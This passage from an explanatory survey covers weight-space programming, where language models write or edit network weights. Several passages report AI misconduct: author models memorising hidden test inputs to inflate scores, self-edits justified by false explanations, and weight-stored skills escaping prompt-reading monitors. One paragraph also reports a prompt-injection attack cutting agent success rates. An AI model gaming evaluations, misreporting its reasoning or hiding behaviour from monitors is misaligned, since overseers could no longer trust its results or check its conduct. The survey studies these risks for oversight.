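This method could help oversight by letting anyone who can explain a mistake correct a model within seconds. Compiling adds little delay. A full run on ALFWorld's familiar rooms took 608 seconds with vSFT and 592 with Reflexion. The feedback list is also useful to auditors. Because every adapter starts from the original weights, an auditor with the list and the generator can rebuild any version of the agent, or delete one correction and recompile the rest. Removing a single lesson is harder with fine-tuning.

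But the experiments don't yet test human oversight. A language model wrote the feedback, and the simulation determined whether an attempt had failed. The process stops at the first success, so an agent that completes the task in a harmful or dishonest way receives no correction. Outside a simulation, someone has to decide what counts as failure and whether the supervisor's diagnosis is right. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that checking feedback will become a bigger problem than producing it.

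Testing the corrected model is harder still. The adapter for a first attempt contains no feedback, but every retry gets a new adapter. With nine retries at each of ALFWorld's 274 games, vSFT can produce up to 2,466 adapters that each run on a single game. Success in that game shows that the correction worked there, but gives little evidence about the rest of the model's behaviour, which the new adapter may also have changed. A merged adapter has a wider effect and a less useful record, because no single document describes the combination. Before putting a new version into service, an operator could run a fixed set of tests that includes tasks unrelated to the correction. These tests would take much longer than compiling the correction, which would remove much of the speed advantage.

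Yu and colleagues count it as an advantage that moving skills out of the prompt leaves their text less exposed to people who want to copy it and attackers who try to override it. In one attack on familiar ALFWorld rooms, malicious instructions cut the prompted agent's success rate from 52.9% to 8.6%, and LatentSkill's from 74.3% to 38.6%. Moving the skills also hides them from a monitor that reads prompts. To inspect a skill, an overseer would need the original file and a way to confirm that the adapter in use came from it.

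## Networks written weight by weight by a language model

Nobody can explain why a weight generator such as Text-to-LoRA or SHINE gives a particular weight its value. In weight-space programming, the author model is a general-purpose language model that chooses the weights to fit a plan. It can also write the plan down, so a reviewer can check the weights against it. For some small networks, researchers have also proved that the weights produce the specified output for every permitted input.

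### A Breakout player in a single reply

Takehi and colleagues introduced weight-space programming in an MIT post on 2 November 2026. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write networks for three games from MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games. In one of them, Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the board to keep a ball in play and break bricks. Astra received the game's rules and source code, and a network with every weight set to zero. It had to supply all the weights in one reply, without running code or testing the network.

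The board is a 10 × 10 grid, with six channels that record which kinds of object occupy each cell. This gives the network 600 inputs, each zero or one. They pass through two layers of 32 units to six outputs, one for each action. Each unit also has a bias, a constant that it adds to its sum, so the total number of weights is

(600 × 32 + 32) + (32 × 32 + 32) + (32 × 6 + 6) = 20,486

*Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reports the scores, averaged over 1,000 games. Astra's Breakout network scored 517.4. Takehi and colleagues trained a network of the same architecture for 500 million steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for learning by trial and error, and it scored 25.3. The PPO-trained networks scored higher on the other two games, narrowly on Asterix (55.2 to 53.2) and clearly on Seaquest (88.9 to 53.1).

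*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Breakout network works. Only 815 of its weights (4%) are nonzero, and only six of the 32 first-layer units do anything. Two of them track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle toward that column. The network ignores the bricks because a player who never misses the ball breaks them anyway.

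The units in the second layer act as on/off switches because the weights leading into them are so large, with values in the hundreds and up to 1,000. In a network trained with PPO, nearly all the weights are non-zero, but their median size is 0.08 and the largest is below 9. Training spreads the computation over thousands of small weights, while Astra used a few hundred large ones and had described the purpose of each beforehand.

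Astra also wrote a network of 1.5 million weights for Go on a 9 × 9 board, but Honnibal (2026) points out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that it used Python for this and could run the network up to 50 times. Against a trained network of the same size, Astra's network won 26% to 43% of games when Astra had no trial runs and 70% to 79% when it had 50. Astra was also allowed up to 50 runs for the post's best-known result, an edit to an existing language model. The evidence that a model can write a working network without tools comes from the MinAtar games.

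### The replication and the weak baseline

Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute in London, began repeating the experiments the day after the post appeared. Astra's three new Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307, so the original result was not a fluke. But all three came from the same prompt, and the weakest scored little more than half as much as the best. A reviewer who approves the prompt therefore still has to test each network it produces.

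Astra might have been recalling a Breakout network from its training data. To test this, Goworek and colleagues asked it for networks for two altered games, one with left and right swapped and one with the board upside down. Astra's network for the ordinary game scored 0.5 and 0.0 on these, while the networks it wrote for them averaged 515 on both. This is good evidence that the source text determined the weights. Text-to-LoRA, by contrast, can produce a reasonable adapter from a random description.

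The comparison with training is much less reliable. Goworek and colleagues think the PPO baseline, which scored 25, was poorly tuned, and they cite a 2024 paper in which PPO reached about 679 on MinAtar Breakout. The set-up and scoring may have differed, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. Still, the baseline is a poor guide to what training can achieve, and the result shows only that Astra can write a good player.

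Maier pointed out that a comparison with the same strategy written as ordinary code was also missing. Goworek and colleagues made this comparison by giving several models the same prompt but asking for a Python program. The table shows average Breakout scores.

| Model | Released | Python program | Written network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 78.7 | 31.1 |
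| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 580.2 | 30.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 626.1 | 112.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 695.7 | 456.9 |

Opus 5.5's average for networks counts two runs as zero because the model used up its output limit before writing any weights. Its one finished network scored 336. Claude Opus 5 could already write an excellent program in July, but not an equivalent network. The main improvement by September was in translating a strategy into weights. Every model's program was better than its network, and a reviewer can read the program.

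Two other papers from November 2026 extend the results beyond games. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) describes written networks that steer a real tractor. It argues that a controller trained for one steering delay does not transfer to another, so without written networks the controller would need retraining for each new machine. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for weight-space programming, found that models could write working control policies into blank networks but were not precise enough to repair existing networks without serious damage elsewhere.

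### Handwritten digits

A few rules are enough to play Breakout well, but people usually train networks for tasks whose rules nobody can state. Goworek and colleagues therefore asked Astra for a network that recognizes handwritten digits, again in one reply and without tools. The network had two layers of 32 units, like the game networks, and 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28 × 28 image. Astra did not receive any of the images.

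| Method | Correct on 10,000 test images |
|---|---|
| Astra's written networks, average of three | 49.6% |
| Comparison with the average image of each digit | 82.0% |
| Same architecture, trained on 60,000 images | 96.7% |

Guessing would give about 10%, so Astra turned a general idea of what digits look like into useful weights. The first layer detects strokes, bars, the insides of loops and ink in certain regions, and the second compares the result with several hand-drawn versions of each digit. The network classified 74% to 86% of 0s and 1s correctly, but only 17% to 23% of 9s. A version for digits rotated by a quarter turn scored 49.4%, so recall does not explain this result either. However, a method that only averages the training images for each digit did far better.

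Language models write more accurate networks when they get feedback. In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 fifty attempts at a different network with 5,994 weights. After each attempt, the model received the network's accuracy on 10,000 training images and a table of which digits it had confused. The three final networks scored 88% to 91% on separate test images. In the best run, accuracy began at 71%, so feedback added about 20 points.

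Fable 5.2 used 22 to 27 of its attempts in each run to measure the images, and later set its classifier's weights from the results. The rules prohibited fitting by code, but the final weights still depend on the training images, so the source text plays a smaller role. Someone reading the prompt would know the task and the rules, but the measurements determined many of the weights, much as the teachers' examples do in Compile by Training.

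### Games that the author model had never seen

MinAtar is public, so the models may already know good strategies for it. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) avoided this problem by using 20 unpublished families of puzzle games. The language model received a game's source code, with about half the levels removed, and had to set all 57,289 weights of a network with a fixed architecture that plays the game from the screen. In the main condition, it could submit up to three revisions after reading reports of failures on the levels it had been shown.

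For comparison, Lehmann trained the same network on those levels in several ways. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded. "New appearance" means a familiar level drawn in a different style, with other colours and often a rotated board.

| Source of the weights | Shown levels | Shown levels, new appearance | New levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-6 Astra, with feedback | 80 | 78 | 56 |
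| Trained to imitate an exact solver | 95 | 13 | 11 |
| Trained to imitate the author models' Python programs | 92 | 15 | 10 |
| Trained by PPO | 47 | 12 | 8 |
| Trained to imitate the solver, new levels included | 94 | 94 | 90 |

The written weights generalized far better than the learned ones. In the last row, the same network can play the new levels when its training includes them, so the architecture is not the obstacle. The ordinary learners had less information than the author model. They trained on 15 to 30 starting positions per game, drawn in five styles with different colours, and what they learned did not carry over to other styles. The author model could read the code behind the five styles and was told in its prompt that the tests would use new ones. It wrote detectors that treat many colours alike. Lehmann therefore presents the result as a comparison of information rather than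 a test of learning in general.

That difference in information is important in itself for specification. The trained networks failed in most of the cases their examples left open, whereas a single rule in the source text can cover all such cases.

Python programs written by the four strongest author models solved 97% to 100% of the new levels. The networks these models wrote solved 89% of attempts on easy games, 40% on medium ones, 27% on hard ones and none on the single very hard game, while their programs stayed above 95% at every difficulty. When the models could design their own architecture, the networks' success rate rose to between 68% and 90%. In these networks, 93% of the weights are exactly zero, and most of the rest are small whole numbers or powers of two. Lehmann calls them programs in network form. They are slower than the Python programs, taking 36 milliseconds per move on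 one processor thread compared with 0.8 milliseconds.

A written plan is useful to an auditor only if the network follows it. Lehmann tested this in five successful networks by predicting the effect of disabling parts that the author model had named, then disabling them. Of 17 predictions, 14 were correct. In one network, the author model had labelled some channels as a flood fill, a procedure that spreads outward from a cell to everything connected to it. Setting those channels to zero reduced success on new levels from 97% to 0%. The descriptions were mostly accurate, but three failed predictions are too many for a reviewer to rely on the descriptions alone.

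Written weights are also extremely fragile. Lehmann added random noise to 18 written networks for the fixed architecture. Noise of one part in ten million, relative to the typical weight in each matrix, cut their average success from 51% to 31%, and noise of one part in ten thousand cut it to 5%. PPO training, the usual way to improve a network, had done the same damage by its first saved checkpoint. Even switching the graphics chip to faster, less precise arithmetic changed the decisions of 11 out of 60 networks. Auditors should therefore test a written network on the same hardware settings that the operator will use.

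### Compilers that start from a formal program

The compilers of the 1990s also produced fragile weights, though one system from that period, Towell and Shavlik's KBANN (1994), turned a set of logical rules into the layout and starting weights of a network and then trained it on examples. Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, is the best-known recent compiler. It takes a program in RASP, a small language for describing the operations a transformer can perform, and produces the weights of a transformer that carries out the program. Goworek and colleagues explain that Tracr was meant to give interpretability researchers networks whose workings they already know, so that they can check whether their tools find the right answer.

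A compiler applies fixed translation rules to a language in which every expression has an exact meaning. If the rules are right, every network it produces matches its program, so a reviewer needs to read only the program. An author model starts from English or from a game's source code and also has to invent the method. The rules of Breakout, for example, don't include predicting where the ball will land. Lehmann notes that this process comes with no guarantee of correctness, so someone has to check each network separately.

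In TracrBench (2024), a language model writes a RASP program and Tracr compiles it into model weights. A person can inspect the program, but the resulting network is limited to what RASP can express.

### When running every input is a proof

In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) keep the plain-language specification and prove the finished network correct. In their experiments, the author model receives a specification and a fixed architecture, then writes a short Python program that sets every weight without data or gradient descent.

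Testing such a network on every possible input may not fully verify it, because rounding could make it pass on one machine and fail on another. Networks often run in float32, a number format with 24 significant binary digits. It represents whole numbers exactly up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but rounds 16,777,217 down to 16,777,216. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 twice therefore changes nothing, while adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. The result depends on the order of the additions, which varies between chips and software libraries.

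Bhattacharjee and colleagues give a condition that rules this out. Suppose that all the inputs, weights and biases in a layer are whole numbers. For each unit i, add up the sizes of all the terms in its sum, ignoring their signs:

Mᵢ = Σⱼ |Wᵢⱼ xⱼ| + |bᵢ|

If Mᵢ is at most 2²⁴ for every permitted input, no partial sum can exceed that limit, whatever the order of the additions, so nothing is rounded and the unit's output is exact. This output is again a whole number, so the same argument applies to the next layer. The condition also works for fractions such as quarters or eighths if the sizes are counted in those units. When every layer meets this condition, the float32 network computes exactly what the mathematical formulas give. Running it once on every permitted input then proves what it will output on any machine that uses float32 or finer arithmetic throughout.

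One of their networks imitates the arithmetic-logic unit of a simple processor, which performs one of five operations on two 8-bit numbers, so it has 5 × 256 × 256 = 327,680 possible inputs. The network has 8,840 weights, of which 626 are nonzero. The largest values of Mᵢ in its three layers are 766, 1,279 and 30, and the limit is about 13,000 times the largest of these. The checker ran every possible input in 4.5 seconds and found all the outputs correct. The same check would rarely work on a trained network, because its weights are long fractions whose products need rounding.

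Other networks have too many inputs to test one by one. The Luhn checksum, which catches typing errors in card numbers, has 10¹⁶ possible 16-digit inputs. The checker works through the string digit by digit and merges all beginnings that leave the network's internal sums and the correct checksum in the same state. This leaves 145 states, which take a tenth of a second to check. The table shows selected results.

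| Written network | Inputs covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic | All 327,680 | Exact |
| Luhn checksum | All 10¹⁶ strings | Exact |
| Sudoku checker | All filled grids | Exact |
| Day of the week | All dates from 1600 to 2399 | Exact after one correction |
| Shortest path | Networks of roads of any size, each road 1 to 5 long | Exact up to distance 4,096 |
| US income tax for 2024 | Incomes up to $2 million | Within $1.90 |

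Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified 12 of 15 networks as exact on a stated set of inputs. The three exceptions are the tax network and two networks that interpret noisy signals. No answer is certain to be right for a noisy signal, so the researchers compared those two with the best possible statistical rule.

The calendar network needed the correction because the author model had written one constant from memory as 4 instead of 5, which made the weekday wrong by one day for every date. Any spot check would have caught that, but rarer errors are harder to find. The researchers showed this by changing single weights in their networks at random. The certificates caught all 567 changes that made a network wrong on at least one input, while a test with 20,000 random inputs missed 42 of them.

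### Rules and examples on the same architecture

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained networks of the same architectures on examples. For the calendar task, the examples were dates from 1900 to 2099. The trained networks gave the right weekday for 7% to 15% of dates in other centuries, compared with 14% for guessing.

Gradient descent explains part of this. The network has a separate input for each century digit. The gradient of a first-layer weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, so if that input is zero in every example, the gradient is zero. The weight then keeps its random starting value, apart from any shrinkage the optimizer applies to all weights, and more data from the same two centuries will not change that. Replacing the separate inputs with a single number for the century did not help, because two centuries of dates do not determine the rule for the rest.

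Networks trained on the Luhn checksum stayed at chance even after 10 million examples. Knowing any 15 digits of a card number doesn't help predict whether the whole number is valid, so partial progress on the task barely lowers the loss. Training did succeed on Sudoku. Once the researchers tuned it properly, it reached 100% on every kind of test grid, and they withdrew their earlier claim that it could not.

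As in Lehmann's games, the author model had the rule and the trained network had only examples. The calendar case still shows a difference between specifying a change in words and specifying it with examples. A written specification can cover "all dates from 1600 to 2399" in a few words, while a developer using examples has to notice that the other centuries are missing from them.

### Thirty new specifications

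Luhn checksums and weekdays are familiar problems, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also generated 30 new specifications with random details: ten checksum schemes, ten tables for routing network traffic, five imaginary tax schedules and five imaginary calendars with weeks of five to ten days. A fresh session of Claude Opus 5.5 wrote each network. It could use Python to calculate constants from the specification but was not allowed to run the network before submitting it, and only the first submission counted.

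Of the 30 networks, the 25 for checksums, routing tables and calendars were exact on every input at the first attempt. The other five, which calculated tax, were off by at most 11 cents at every whole-dollar income up to $2 million. None was exact to the cent, but all met the one-dollar tolerance the researchers had set beforehand. The error in the earlier calendar did not recur, apparently because the model calculated its constants from the specification rather than recalling them.

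This success rate is impressive, but the range of problems is narrow. The 30 specifications come from only four families, and the methods repeat. All ten checksum networks, for instance, use the same basic construction, and the prompt included a hint about how to build one, because it mentioned a table for each digit as an example of permitted arithmetic. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model with downloadable weights, passed 23 of the 30 under the same scoring rules, and 25 when it had more room to reason and could run its script to find programming errors. It passed at most one of the five calendars.

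### Wrong answers outside the stated inputs

A certificate covers a stated set of inputs and a stated kind of arithmetic. The shortest-path network illustrates both limits. It works on a map of places joined by roads and stores a "closeness" c for each place, which begins at 4,096 for the starting point and zero everywhere else. In each round, every place v compares its own value with those of its neighbours u, less the length w of the road between them:

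c_new(v) = max( c(v), max over u of [ c(u) − w(u, v) ] )

After enough rounds, c equals 4,096 minus the shortest distance, or zero if that would be negative. The network's answer is 4,096 − c. The researchers checked the update on all 17 million combinations of values that can occur. Every round repeats the same update, so this check proves the result for maps of any size.

The proof also shows exactly where the network fails. At any distance beyond 4,096, c is zero and the answer is 4,096. Along a chain of roads of length 5, the network correctly gives 4,095 as the distance to the 819th place, but it gives 4,096 for the next place, which is at 4,100. Bhattacharjee and colleagues predicted this point of failure from the proof, then confirmed it by running the network. Their ordinary tests had missed it because they used only maps of up to 200 places, where no distance can exceed 995.

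Operators often run networks in 16-bit arithmetic to make them faster, but the same weights then give a wrong answer at the first place along that chain. The correct value there is 4,096 − 5 = 4,091, and the standard 16-bit format can represent only even numbers in that range.

None of these failures produces an error message. The calendar network returns a weekday for a date that doesn't exist. A network that counts the hydrogen atoms in a molecule reports zero for an atom with more bonds than chemistry allows, and a gene finder treats unknown letters in a DNA sequence as lying outside any gene. For most of the networks, a simple check in the surrounding software would prevent this, such as validating the date first or flagging any distance of exactly 4,096. These checks have to be kept with the weights, because nothing in the weight file shows a later user that they are needed.

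### Certificates need a rule that could be code

Certifying a network requires a formal rule that gives the right output for every permitted input, and anyone who has such a rule can usually run it directly as an ordinary program. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that the program is simpler when the rule is used on its own. They see a use for certified networks where the hardware runs only networks, or where an exact component is needed inside a larger model whose other parts are learned. They did not certify any transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

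People most want to compile English into weights for tasks outside this range. No formal rule defines which emails are urgent, so nobody could certify the email function from Program-as-Weights, and the same is true of recognizing a handwritten 9. For such tasks, a reviewer has to test samples instead.

Even where a certificate is possible, it does not cover the step from English to the formal rule. For the 30 new specifications, the same model family wrote both the networks and the reference solutions. If a network and its reference solution contain the same misinterpretation of the specification, the check will pass. The specification can also be wrong. For example, a network that correctly implements last year's tax schedule would still receive a certificate.

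## Language models edited from a written objective

In the best-known experiment in weight-space programming, Takehi and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to make an existing model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics, an objective that no certificate could cover. Astra could inspect the model's 800 million or so weights in Python and test its edits on practice problems, but it was not allowed to use gradients. It changed 0.016% of the weights, and accuracy on the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Accuracy improved mainly because the edit stopped the model from repeating itself.

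### What Astra changed

Qwen3.5-0.8B writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it often gets stuck repeating the same few lines, a problem its model card warns about. In the tests, the model could write up to 32,768 tokens per problem, and 93% of its answers to MATH-500 reached that limit.

*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reconstructs the edit from Astra's published logs. Each layer of the model adds its output to a list of 1,024 numbers kept for each token, called the residual stream. Astra wrote four short passages of productive reasoning and a looping version of each, then ran all eight texts through the model. It averaged the residual stream over the looping texts, subtracted the average over the productive ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction u in which the stream moves when the model loops.

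Astra then edited layers 15 and 19 to push the other way. Each has a matrix W that turns 3,584 hidden activations h into the 1,024 numbers that the layer adds to the stream. The output is a sum of W's columns, with column wⱼ multiplied by activation hⱼ. The amount of u in a column is u·wⱼ, and the edit subtracts a multiple α of it:

wⱼ → wⱼ − α (u·wⱼ) u

With α = 1, the column no longer has any component along u. With α = 6, the component is reversed and five times as large. Astra chose the columns and the strength by trial and error, testing each version on a new batch of practice problems:

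| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| Random direction | 12.5% |
| Every column, α = 1 | 33% |
| Every column, α = 3 | 48% |
| 64 columns per layer, α = 6 | 55% |

The final edit used the 64 columns in each layer that wrote the most u on looping text, which comes to 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights. Finding them took far longer than finding u. Barry puts the search for u at 15 minutes and the search for columns and strengths at about eight hours. The whole run took 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours of waiting during a service outage, according to Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*. Franzen also lists the results, which include GSM8K and IFEval, a test of following instructions:

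| Measure | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers reaching the token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

The original model finished 7.0% of its answers to MATH-500 and got 7.9% right, so almost everything it finished must have been correct. The edited model finished 66.9% and got 48.1% right, so it improved by finishing many more answers. The finished answers were no more accurate than before, presumably because they now included harder problems.

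### Why a rank-one edit affects other inputs

The edit moves each chosen column only along u, so the change to a whole layer is ΔW = uvᵀ, where v holds one number per column. This matrix has rank one, like the smallest possible LoRA adapter. Putting a prompt's effect into a layer's weights leads to the same form. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi and Wunder, 2025) builds on the finding that a prompt's influence corresponds mathematically to an implicit weight update. The derivation for the simplest case takes only a few lines.

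Suppose a layer multiplies its input by W. At some token the input is a without the prompt and a' with it, because the prompt has changed what earlier layers computed. The aim is a change D that makes the layer treat a as if it were a':

(W + D)a = Wa'

Subtracting Wa from both sides gives Da = W(a' − a). Many matrices satisfy this, and the one with the smallest entries overall is

D = W(a' − a)aᵀ / |a|²

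Multiplying it by a confirms the result, because aᵀa = |a|² cancels the denominator. For any other input y, the same change gives

Dy = W(a' − a) (a·y) / |a|²

The layer's output for y therefore shifts in proportion to the overlap a·y, so only inputs at right angles to a are unaffected. Suppose W is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, with a = (1, 0), a' = (1, 1) and y = (0.6, 0.8). Then a' − a = (0, 1) and a·y = 0.6, so the output for y shifts by (0, 0.6), from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.6, 1.4), even though nothing in the derivation specified how the prompt should affect y.

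Astra's edit works the same way, adding (v·h)u for hidden activations h. For the edit to leave ordinary reasoning alone, v·h has to be close to zero outside loops. In the runs recorded in TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground*, the added term was two to four times as large inside loops as elsewhere. The evidence is limited to four loops and one control, but it suggests that the edit also affects ordinary reasoning, though less strongly.

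### Simpler methods and uneven results

Barry noticed that Astra had been solving a standard optimization problem by hand. The ideal v pushes looping tokens away from u by at least some amount δ, moves productive tokens by at most ε, and has few nonzero entries:

minimize Σⱼ |vⱼ|

subject to v·h ≤ −δ for looping tokens and |v·h| ≤ ε for productive ones

This is a linear program, which an ordinary solver can handle. In practice no v meets every constraint, so the program penalizes violations rather than forbidding them. Barry ran it once with Astra's u and once with a direction from the model's own output, using a simple repetition detector to label the loops.

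| Edit | Weights changed | GSM8K | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14.1 | 7.0 | 22.9 |
| Astra's | 130,188 | 68.2 | 50.9 | 61.9 |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 69.6 | 51.7 | 59.7 |
| Linear program, detector's direction | 16,271 | 65.4 | 47.8 | 60.4 |

The last edit uses no author model, and it recovers nearly all of the gain while changing an eighth as many weights. Its specification is also precise, so an auditor could label the loops in new text and check how often the two inequalities hold. Such a check would be impossible for an objective like "better at mathematics". *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) goes further and replaces the author model with a general set of closed-form updates.

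Astra had already identified looping as the problem before these comparisons, and that was arguably the more useful part of its work. But Goedecke (2026) argues in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that a good human researcher could have identified the problem too. The model wasn't bad at mathematics itself, and the looping was easy to find in its output.

As a control, Takehi and colleagues tested Astra on Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely loops. Astra raised the model's MATH-500 score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. They concluded that an edit can free a blocked ability but cannot add one the model never had.

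The Qwen result also depended heavily on a single run. Maier points out that Astra made one attempt with each budget of forward passes, and that more passes did not always help. The IFEval score was 49.0% with 10 passes but 39.9% with 25, and the MATH-500 score with 25 was only 14.1%. The headline figures come from the run with 50 passes, and nobody knows how much a second run with the same budget would differ. Maier also notes that Takehi and colleagues did not compare the edit with ways of stopping loops that need less computation, such as changing how the model samples its next token.

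### Sixteen examples, or one sentence

Skianis and Likas (2026) make a fairer comparison with fine-tuning in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*. They gave four author models the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B and sixteen examples of a simple task, such as giving a word's antonym, naming a country's capital or doubling a number. Each author model could run the network fifty times, again without gradients. The edited network then had to do the task with only the new word or number in its prompt. Averaged over six tasks, the unedited network scored 0.3% with that prompt and 89.3% when the prompt also included the sixteen examples.

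| Source of the weight change | Finished runs | All runs | Only the sixteen examples allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 88.5% | 89.7% | 79.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.5% | not tested |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 93.0% | 87.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 92.6% | 81.0% |
| Fine-tuning, four methods | 86.5% to 88.2% | same | same |

The finished edits match fine-tuning on the same examples, and none of the differences is statistically reliable. The last column explains part of this success. The author models already knew the tasks, so they typed in extra examples of their own, and in some runs these covered up to 98% of the hidden test inputs. When Skianis and Likas prohibited this, only Gemini stayed close to fine-tuning. (The figure for Fable 5.1 comes from one set of examples, the others from three.)

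In another condition, Gemini received only a sentence naming the task and the form of the answer, along with sixteen inputs without answers. Fourteen of the 18 runs finished, and those edits scored 94% on new items. A sentence can evidently replace labelled data, because the author model supplies the labels.

The edit that a written objective produces depends on the inputs supplied with it. Skianis and Likas also gave Gemini all the test inputs without answers. The edited networks scored 100% on those inputs, but on new items they scored only 7% for antonyms, 17% for capitals and 0% for French translations, because Gemini had stored the answers one by one. For doubling and adding seven, it wrote general rules that also worked on new numbers. But the rule for adding seven ruined the network's ability to predict ordinary text. The network's perplexity, which rises as predictions get worse,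 went from 17 to 752,686. Someone who approved the objective could have received a general skill, a lookup table or a broken model, each with a perfect score on the inputs provided.

### When the wording changes

Changing the question format hurt the edits much more than it hurt prompting. All the examples had the form "Input: … Output: …". When Skianis and Likas switched to a question-and-answer format, Fable 5.1's edits fell to 13% and Opus 5.5's to 31%. A fine-tuned rank-one update kept 48%, and the unedited network with examples in its prompt kept 89%.

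The cause is visible in the sparsest edits. Examples in a prompt shift the residual stream in a nearly constant direction, which researchers call a task vector. The author models often measured this vector, v, and wrote it into a hidden unit that had been nearly silent. They gave the unit a key k, which detects the "Input/Output" format. For a residual stream x, it adds about

(k·x)² v

when k·x is between 0 and 1. Squaring protects unrelated text better than the plain rank-one formula does. An overlap of 0.1 lets through a tenth of the change under that formula, but only a hundredth here. It also means that the unit barely responds to a new format with a small overlap. In the edits of this type that worked, the strongest units typically reached an activation of 6.1 on the task they were written for and 4.0 on the five others, while ordinary text left them at zero. They recognize the format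 much better than the task.

The selective unit makes a large difference. A scripted version of the rank-one update without a detector averaged only 13%, even in the original format. Skianis and Likas say a better implementation might do more. One reason for the low average is that a prompt changes the input differently at every token, so no single D can reproduce its effect at all of them.

When GPT-6 Astra was told that its edits had to work in four specific wordings, average accuracy across them rose from 32% to 78%. But accuracy in the original format fell from 93% to 84%, and the typical edit became sixteen times as large. In five other wordings that Astra hadn't been told about, these edits scored 20.9%. Fine-tuned models scored 17% to 30%, while putting examples in the prompt gave 79.9%. Both ways of changing the weights therefore generalize poorly to new wordings, and fine-tuning's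 lead in the question-and-answer format doesn't seem to extend to other formats.

Small edits usually left ordinary text prediction intact. None of the 44 edits that changed fewer than 100,000 weights raised perplexity by more than 5%, while 5 of the 14 that changed over 10 million did. Edit size is an imperfect predictor of damage, though. Gemini's edits reduced the network's accuracy on the other five tasks by 13 points on average, and two of those edits changed only 4,478 weights.

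### Abilities that an edit can add

The Gemma control suggests that editing only uncovers abilities the model already has. Hennara, Hreden and colleagues (2026) tested this on image tasks in *Edits Without Abilities*, using the same Qwen3.5-0.8B, which also accepts images. Claude Opus 5.5 edited the weights in twelve runs covering handwriting, printed documents, tables and visual mathematics. The private test sets were on a separate computer that Claude could not access.

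The largest gain was on English documents, where the share of wrong characters fell from 0.67 to 0.36. The model could already read the pages but often began its answer in the wrong format, and the edit corrected its choice of first token. On English handwriting, word errors fell by about 40% while character errors hardly moved. The reference texts put a space before each punctuation mark, and the edit taught the model to do the same, so the drop in word errors overstates how much better the model became at reading handwriting.

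In the Arabic handwriting task, the main obstacle was that the model had trouble reading the script. The author model calculated that even a perfect boost to the model's preferred token would raise the probability of the correct token only from 0.269 to 0.30. One run cut the character error rate from 0.82 to 0.66 by making the output more consistent, but the run with the larger budget raised it to 0.90. Hennara and colleagues had already shown that ordinary training can teach small models to read Arabic.

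Some edits can add abilities, however. When Skianis and Likas moved to a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, it scored 100% at counting the letters in a word and 99% at giving the last letter with Gemini's edits. Without them, it scored 86% and 69% with examples in its prompt, and 53% and 78% with fine-tuned LoRA adapters. Gemini had worked out the answers from the spelling of every token in the vocabulary and written them into the weights. *Weight-Space Micromachines* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) describes agents that write separate modules, such as a calculator, and attach them to a frozen model. The modules stay off until needed. They raised a small Qwen base model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, from 41% to 55%.

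An author model can thus add an ability when it can state the rule behind that ability, as with the networks written from scratch. It cannot state a rule for reading Arabic handwriting. It is therefore important for author models to recognize which requests they cannot fulfil, and current ones seem to be bad at this.

*WeightBench* tests whether a model can tell impossible edits from difficult ones. Some of its 42 tasks ask for an edit that would require knowledge the network never had, which the author model should decline. These are mixed with edits that are difficult but possible. Three Claude models scored between 0.49 and 0.50, about the same as random guessing. GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.26, although the benchmark gives zero to any run that its automatic audit flags, so some low scores may rise after human review. The exact scores are imprecise because there are only five tasks of this kind,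 but none of the four models showed any sign of the skill.

For actual repairs, the benchmark combines success with its costs:

S = G · e^(−2.23D) · (1 − 0.1u) · (1 − 0.1c)

G is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieved, and D is the loss on unrelated tests. The size of the edit, u, and the computation used, c, are fractions of what the task allows. A 10% loss on unrelated tests lowers the score by a fifth. The best average score on the repair tasks was 0.57. When the network was a language model, no author model came close to a repair fitted by gradient descent. Part of that gap is due to unequal access to information, because the reference solution for about half of the benchmark's tasks used information that the author model did not have.

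### Edits that work for the wrong reasons

*Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows that a successful edit can come with a false explanation. This matters because asking the author model for its reasons is an obvious way to check an edit. In the study, Qwen3.5-0.8B edited its own weights. In each round, it received some statistics about its weights, proposed a change and gave a reason. The system kept the change if the edited model solved more practice problems.

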